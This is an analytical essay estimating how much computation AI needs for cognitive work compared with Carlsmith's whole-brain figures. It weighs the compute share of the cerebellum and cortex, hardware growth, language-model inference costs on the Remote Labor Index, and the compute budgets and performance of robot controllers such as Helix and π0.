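| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1,000,000 |
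| **Firing decisions, FLOP/s** | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The spike rate estimates are based mainly on energy use. Lennie (2003) calculated that the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many older compute estimates used a rate of about 100 per second, which Carlsmith considers too high.

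One FLOP per arriving spike is only enough to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for more complex processing. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allots 40 FLOP to the way each input rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

The low figure for firing decisions, 100 FLOP/s per neuron, assumes one very simple operation every 10 milliseconds, like those in artificial neural networks. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns needs about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The high figure is based on the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates the flow of ions through the neuron's membrane and takes 120 operations for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s.

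Firing decisions can take as much compute as synaptic transmission, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. This is because the model recomputes each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not it spikes, but computes a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second at most on these figures.

For learning, Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, so this term also reaches 10^17 FLOP/s at the high end. After rounding, the total ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and his central figure is 10^15. The close match between the terms is weak evidence that any of them is right, because he started from one operation per arriving spike and added a hundredfold margin. He says that his low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent.

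### What the cerebellum contributes to each term

Suppose that synaptic transmission and firing decisions each take 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of their ranges. Leaving out the cerebellum removes 80 percent of the neurons, which cuts the compute for firing decisions to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The compute for synaptic transmission depends on the number of arriving spikes. If spikes arrive equally often at every synapse, the cerebellum receives about 6 percent of them, the same as its share of synapses, and leaving it out cuts transmission to 9.4 × 10^14. The total falls from 2 × 10^15 to 1.14 × 10^15, a reduction of 43 percent. Learning also depends on arriving spikes, so including another 10^15 for it lowers the reduction to 31 percent.

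With the Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron and the lowest compute estimate for synapses, firing decisions make up nearly the whole total, and leaving out the cerebellum reduces it by about 80 percent. With the highest estimate for synapses and the lowest for neurons, leaving out the cerebellum reduces the total by about 6 percent.

Synapses would account for a larger share of the compute under two other ways of modelling the brain. The first reduces the computation for neurons. Christiano suggested adding up a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then working out all its spikes at once, while Sarpeshkar budgets 1,200 FLOP each time a neuron spikes and nothing in between. On Sarpeshkar's budget, 10^11 neurons spiking once per second would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the high figure. The second increases the computation for synapses. Some simulations update every synapse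 every millisecond, which takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one operation per update, far more than simple neuron models need.

The 6 percent would be wrong if neurons spiked much more often in one region than in another. Most of the cerebellum's synapses receive their spikes from granule cells. Howarth and colleagues assumed in their energy budget that granule cells spike 3 times per second and cortical neurons 4 times, which would put the cerebellum's share of arriving spikes just under 5 percent. If granule cells spiked at that rate but cortical neurons spiked only 0.16 times per second, as Lennie calculated, the share would be 54 percent. If 85 percent of the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells were also silent, as recordings from rats suggested, the share would fall to 15 percent. The 54 percent is a poor estimate because it combines a rat figure with one derived by a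 different method, but it shows how much the synaptic term depends on spike rates.

### Whether every neuron should cost the same

Carlsmith assigns the same amount of compute to every neuron, which probably overstates the cerebellum's share of the compute for firing decisions. In one of his illustrations, a simple model neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each, then applies a function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. By the same rule, a cerebellar granule cell with four inputs takes 14 FLOP.

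A Purkinje cell would need far more compute than either, but there are few of them. If every neuron's compute depended on its number of inputs in this way, the cerebellum would account for 4 to 7 percent of the compute for firing decisions instead of 80 percent, based on the cell and synapse counts given earlier. That is about its share of synapses, because counting inputs is nearly the same as counting synapses. With a milder adjustment, in which a granule cell needs a tenth as much compute as other neurons, the cerebellum's share would still fall to 29 percent.

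The assumption that every neuron takes the same compute to model matters most for the highest estimates. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron with 1,278 synaptic inputs. They needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that running the network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. He doesn't treat this as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might do as well. But even if all cortical neurons are that complicated, a cerebellar neuron with four inputs probably isn't. Counting 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s only for each of the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum gives about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, almost six times less. This lower estimate still covers the whole brain if cerebellar neurons take little compute to model.

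The opposite error is also possible. Ray Kurzweil based one of his whole-brain estimates on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which took about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. He multiplied that rate by 10^11 neurons to get 10^15. If cortical neurons do more than cerebellar ones, the rate per neuron is too low for the cortex. Subtracting 80 percent of the total to exclude the cerebellum would then leave an estimate for the cortex based entirely on a simulation of the cerebellum.

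### Removing one region after another

The table shows how much of the brain remains after three successive cuts. Each row includes the cuts above it.

| Parts left out | Neurons left | Synapses left | Energy use left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cerebellum | 20% | 94% | 90% |
| Motor cortex as well | 19% | 90% | 86% |
| All mapped sensory cortex as well | 10% | 50% | 48% |

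The neuron column combines the count by Azevedo and colleagues with the assumptions that motor cortex has 3 percent of the cortex's neurons and that motor and mapped sensory cortex together have 54 percent. The other two columns use 6 percent of the synapses and 10 percent of the energy use for the cerebellum. They divide the cortex by surface area, with 4 percent for motor cortex and 47 percent for all the mapped regions. They exclude the thalamus, the brainstem and the rest of the brain's core.

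The energy column also assumes that white matter is left out along with the cortex above it. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, cortical grey matter uses about half of the brain's glucose and the cerebellum uses 13 percent. If a machine had to keep the equivalent of all the white matter and the brain's core, the energy use remaining in the last row would be about 63 percent instead of 48.

When compute is estimated from neurons, almost all of the reduction before the last row comes from leaving out the cerebellum, and the last row halves what remains. When it is estimated from synapses or energy, most of the reduction comes from leaving out the sensory cortex. Leaving out the motor cortex changes little on any measure. An AI that controls no movement but still looks at charts and screens therefore saves at most 14 percent by energy and 10 percent by synapses, unless it can process images with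 much less compute than the brain uses.

Leaving out the whole cerebellum also probably removes too much, since evidence suggests that much of it takes part in thinking. If only a third of it serves movement and the primary senses, and its neurons are evenly spread, leaving out that third removes 23 billion neurons. That leaves 73 percent of the brain's neurons and lowers a compute estimate based on neuron count by a factor of only 1.4.

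Carlsmith's mechanistic formula doesn't include energy, but he uses energy to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle gives the minimum heat that a device must release when it erases one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's power of at most 20 watts allows no more than 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Halving the energy halves this limit but still leaves it millions of times higher than 10^15, so no cut in the table makes it a useful guide to how much compute thinking needs. Converting erasures into FLOP also requires assumptions about how the brain computes.

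### How large the savings are

The largest reduction in the estimate is about tenfold when the parts left out are measured by neurons, and about twofold when they are measured by synapses or energy. But Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000. For a model with a unit for every neuron and synapse, he gives a 60 percent chance that the compute required is in this range, 15 percent that it is lower and 25 percent that it is higher.

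The choice of whole-brain figure can therefore affect the estimate more than the choice of regions to leave out. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how much machine cognition the world's energy supply could support. It uses 10^16 FLOP/s for one brain, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and doesn't subtract any region. Applying the largest cut based on neuron counts to that central figure would leave about 10^15, Carlsmith's starting figure for the whole brain.

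A better understanding of the brain might reduce the compute estimate more than leaving parts out would. Carlsmith cites evidence that about ten variables describe most of the joint activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A machine might be able to compute those variables directly, without modelling each neuron. He doesn't estimate the size of the reduction, but thinks it could bring the compute needed far below his range. It would also apply to association cortex, which every cut in the table leaves intact.

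Growth in hardware gives another way to judge the size of these factors. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the time it takes for sales to grow by a given factor is:

Years = log(factor) ÷ log(2.5)

Compute growth takes 1.8 years to cover a factor of five and 2.5 years to cover the tenfold cut in the last row. The twofold cuts by synapses and energy take about nine or ten months. Leaving out only the cerebellum makes a difference of less than a month by synapses and about six weeks by energy. Covering the full range from 10^13 to 10^17 takes ten years. These times would be shorter if growth returned to the 2023 rate of roughly sixfold a year, when a factor of five would have taken eleven months.

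The conversion assumes that steady growth continues, and it gives no date for human-level AI, which also depends on software. AI developers already have chips fast enough to run one brain's worth of compute. Sharma gives the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026, as about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s on four-bit numbers. In raw operations, that is 50 times Carlsmith's central figure, although he thinks a brain model would need eight-bit numbers, and real workloads run well below peak speed. At a tenth of the peak, one chip could supply five systems that each need 10^15 FLOP/s. If each system needed only a fifth as much compute, the chip could supply 25, provided it had enough memory.

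### Learning and training

Part of Carlsmith's estimate covers learning during a task. He includes it because learning a new task is itself something the brain can do, although many tasks end before the brain's slower changes take effect. Most current AI systems do much of their learning in training, and their weights stay fixed while they work. In artificial networks, a step of the standard training method adds about as much compute as running the network takes, so leaving it out halves the total. Removing all the mapped cortex, measured by its share of synapses, gives an equally large reduction. A machine may still need some of the compute for learning, because rapid changes at synapses may be part of how people hold information in mind during a task.

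Leaving out a region reduces the compute needed for each run of the system during training by the same factor as in use. If a system a fifth of the size also needed only a fifth as many examples, total training compute would fall 25-fold. The relevant hardware may also grow faster. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. At that rate, a fivefold reduction in training compute equals about 16 months of growth, and a 25-fold reduction about 33 months.

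However, a smaller system might need more examples or fail to learn at all. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggested that the brain might need so many neurons because it learns online, meaning continually from experience as it arrives. The extra neurons and synapses might make it more likely to find a good solution. Once it has found one, much less compute might be enough to approximate the result.

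If Marblestone is right, a trained system could run on less than one FLOP per arriving spike, the low end of Carlsmith's range, but its developers could not assume the same reduction in compute for training. He offered this only as a possibility, and his best guess for a model of the brain was 10 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike.

The idea makes it harder to decide whether to leave out the cerebellum. If the cerebellum matters more for learning than for using what a person has learned, as Fiez and Stoodley suspect, a trained system could do without an equivalent, though a system in training might need one. But a developer can store millions of examples and show them to a system repeatedly and in any order, whereas a child has to learn from each experience as it happens. If the extra neurons are there because learning that way is difficult, an AI trained on stored examples may not need them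 even while it learns.

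## What AI systems spend on thinking and on movement

There are already language models that do cognitive work without a body and robots that move. One can estimate how much arithmetic each performs per second and compare it with 10^15 FLOP/s.

### A test of paid cognitive work

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The work includes architecture, product design, game development, data analysis and video production. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators judge whether its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

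In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same source gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index covers only part of cognitive work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with other people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. But to complete the architectural drawings or animation in the index, a system has to handle images as well as text. It therefore needs something like the brain's vision, though not its control of the muscles.

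### What a language model takes to run

A language model processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, it multiplies every weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It uses about 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens per second, which is about 1/270 of 10^15 FLOP/s. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which becomes substantial in very long texts.

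DeepSeek-V3 is two years old and much less capable than Fable 5.2. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, which may be far larger than DeepSeek-V3. Still, a model generating 50 tokens per second would need 10 trillion active parameters to use 10^15 FLOP/s.

An agent can also run many streams of text at once. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each working on part of a job. At DeepSeek-V3's rate, about 270 streams would together use 10^15 FLOP/s, the whole-brain estimate. A larger team of agents can use more compute per second than that, though it may also finish much sooner than a person would.

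Comparing the totals for a whole project avoids this problem. At the whole-brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the 11.5 hours of the median project come to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 would have to write about 560 million tokens to use that much. Fable 5.2's output costs $40 per million tokens, so the freelancer's $200 would buy only 5 million. A model would need more than 4 trillion active parameters to use 4 × 10^19 FLOP writing that many tokens. Reading new text takes about as much compute per token as writing but costs only $8 per million, so a model that spent the whole $200 on reading would need about 830 billion active parameters. An agent that costs no more than the freelancer therefore probably uses less compute than the whole-brain estimate for the same job, unless its model is very large. On some projects, though, an agent may cost more than the freelancer.

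For the projects that AI can already do, this favours the view that cognitive work needs less compute than the whole-brain estimate. It gives less support to the idea that the reduction comes from leaving out the senses and movement. In the previous section, leaving them out lowered the estimate by at most tenfold, and only if compute is proportional to neurons. If the real gap is anywhere near 270-fold, most of it must have another cause. The models may use better methods than the brain for this work, or the whole-brain estimate may be too high. Either would support the view that the brain's division of resources is a poor guide to AI compute.

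Fable 5.2 still fails on 59 percent of the projects, and those may need far more compute. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that AI's advantage over people shrinks as it takes on tasks that suit the brain better. He estimates that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the work done by OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He therefore expects AI that can do all remote work to need, at first, at least as much compute as the people it replaces, at 10^15 FLOP/s each. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched only about four million people.

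Erdil in effect applies the whole-brain estimate to cognitive work alone, which Carlsmith did not do. He adds that in early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 or equivalent chip. An H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. That revenue is close to the world's economic output per person, so AI was not producing much more value per FLOP than people were. But revenue is a poor measure of the compute a task needs, because competition can push the price of a service far below the value of the work, and many of the chips were training new models instead of serving customers. The shrinking speed advantage is better evidence. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent shows that AI has since become able to do much more of this work, but it doesn't show how much compute each project took.

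### Robots with a large model and a small one

Many recent robots run on two linked models. A large one interprets camera images and instructions, and a smaller one turns the result into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also combines separate models for reasoning and action. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, and Physical Intelligence, which develops software for many kinds of robot, have published enough about their systems for a rough estimate of how much computation each model does.

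Figure's *Helix*, from 2025, describes a controller for a humanoid's upper body. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the command seven to nine times a second. It passes a summary to a model with 80 million parameters, which sets the positions of the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Each model runs on its own low-power processor inside the robot.

In *π0*, by Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), the large model has 3 billion parameters and the "action expert" has 300 million. The action expert plans 50 movements at a time, starting with random numbers and refining them in ten steps into a usable sequence. Most of the robots make 50 movements a second and carry out 25 before the models process a new view of the scene, so both run every half second. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), describes a successor with 4 billion parameters in the large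 model and 860 million in the action expert. The successor uses only five refining steps and plans again after 15 or 25 movements.

The compute for each half is:

FLOP/s = 2 × parameters × tokens per pass × passes per second

A pass is one run through the network, and each refining step takes one pass. The models also turn images into tokens, but neither company gives the total number of tokens per pass, so the table assumes 300 for both halves of Helix and 1,000 for the large models of π0 and π0.7, which take images from several cameras. The action experts handle one token for each of the 50 planned movements. For π0.7, the table assumes a new plan after every 25 movements.

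| Controller | Large model, FLOP/s | Movement model, FLOP/s | Movement model's share of parameters | Movement model's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 3.4 × 10^13 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 1% | 22% |
| π0 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^11 | 9% | 5% |
| π0.7 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 8.6 × 10^11 | 18% | 5% |

The shares depend on the assumed token counts. Halving the number of tokens in π0's large model would raise the movement share to about 9 percent. Helix's 22 percent also includes some vision processing, because its small model processes the camera images too. π0.7 can also use a 14-billion-parameter model that generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Including that model would lower the movement share.

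Black and colleagues timed π0 on a consumer graphics card and found that each plan took 46 milliseconds for interpreting images and instructions and 27 for generating movements. Generating movements took 37 percent of the time but only about 5 percent of the arithmetic, probably because it runs as ten small passes, one after another, which leave much of the chip idle.

The cerebellum and motor cortex together have about 81 percent of the brain's neurons, but only about 10 percent of its synapses and 14 percent of its energy use. No movement model in the table uses close to 81 percent of its controller's compute. If only a third of the cerebellum serves movement, the neuron share falls to about 27 percent, which is close to Helix's figure. The robots therefore do not support treating four fifths of a whole-brain estimate as the compute for movement. They fit the synapse and energy shares better,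 but this may be a coincidence, because engineers choose the size of a movement model largely for speed. Black and colleagues made their action expert small because it has to run ten times for every plan, so its size reflects the speed of the hardware more than the amount of computation good movement takes.

All three controllers use between 1/80 and 1/20 of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is still several times more than DeepSeek-V3 uses to write 50 tokens a second. Most of the extra compute goes to processing the scene again several times a second. These robots use more compute to see and interpret the scene than to move.

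*Introducing Helix 02* describes a third model that Figure added later, a network of 10 million parameters that keeps the whole body balanced and coordinated. This is close to the traditional account of what the cerebellum does. The network receives the positions of the joints and the motion of the body, but not images, and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. If each pass handles the equivalent of one token, the network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Four fifths of 10^15 FLOP/s would be 40,000 times as much. Figure filmed the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions, which included carrying dishes while walking and closing a drawer with its hip.

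The film shows that a robot can walk and carry things with a very small balance controller, but it doesn't show how often the robot drops them. Training the controller took much more compute than running it does. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel.

### How well the robots move

How much we can learn from these small movement models depends on how well the robots move. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 robot controllers on 42 simulated tasks and ten of them on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. The real tasks included hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger and capping a pen. For comparison, expert operators did the same tasks by remote control.

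| Test | Best robot controller | Expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| All simulated tasks | 8.8% | 76.0% |
| Simulated tasks that need precision | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Real robots | 12.8% | 100% |

The operators used the same arms and grippers, so the machinery was good enough and the problem was in the controllers. The operators were unusually skilled, with more than 1,500 hours of practice on real robots, and had helped collect the controllers' training examples. But their skill alone can't explain the gap between 12.8 and 100 percent.

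Part of the difficulty is perception. On simulated tasks designed to test adaptability, the controller with the best overall results lost 93 percent of its score when Chen and colleagues changed the lighting, the background and the clutter on the table. They suggest that even a controller that recognises the right object may misjudge where it is, or fail to recover from a small error. Because such failures involve both perception and movement, they don't show how much more compute each would need.

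Ai and colleagues report better results for π0.7, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Its success rate was often above 90 percent on tasks from its training, and 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. It folded shirts with a pair of arms it had never used for laundry and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the arms remotely and were also new to folding with them, managed 80.6 percent. But remote control is a severe handicap, and people folding shirts with their own hands would hardly ever fail. The older π0 succeeded in at most 6.4 percent of attempts on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA whose rankings closely follow those from real robots.

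The size of the movement models is therefore weak evidence that movement takes little compute. Erdil argued in his earlier discussion of Moravec's paradox that the brain's methods for movement are unusually good, and the robots' poor results are what one would expect if he is right. Those results are also consistent with keeping the whole-brain estimate for a machine that has to do everything a person can, but they are not a reason to apply it to a machine that only does cognitive work.

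### Language models that control robots

A general-purpose model has since done much better than the specialised controllers. Anthropic reports 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, four months after Chen and colleagues found 8.8 percent for the best of 30 controllers. The comparison is rough because RoboDojo has both a success rate and a score that gives partial credit, and Anthropic's table has a single figure. But even with partial credit, the specialised controllers' best average score was 13.1 percent.

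The result may depend heavily on how Anthropic connected the model to the arms. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on simulated and real robots in July 2026. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None could make a humanoid stand up from the ground. They did far better when they instructed a controller that had already learned to move, though even the best models usually made it slightly less successful than it was alone. The strongest models did help with tasks that the controller couldn't do alone.

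Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the language models produced one every two and a half to five seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next command. Pausing a simulation this way can hide how much compute a model uses for each second of movement.

If Fable 5.2 worked out every movement as it went, its score suggests that moving well takes much more compute than the small controllers have. That would also support Narayanan's doubt that reasoning is separate from perception and movement, since a model built mainly for cognitive work would be moving arms better than models built to move them. But a language model can also write a short program that controls the robot, and then movement takes almost no compute. In the July tests, programs written by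 three Claude models kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many tokens Fable 5.2 used for each task and how many of those it used before the arms began to move.
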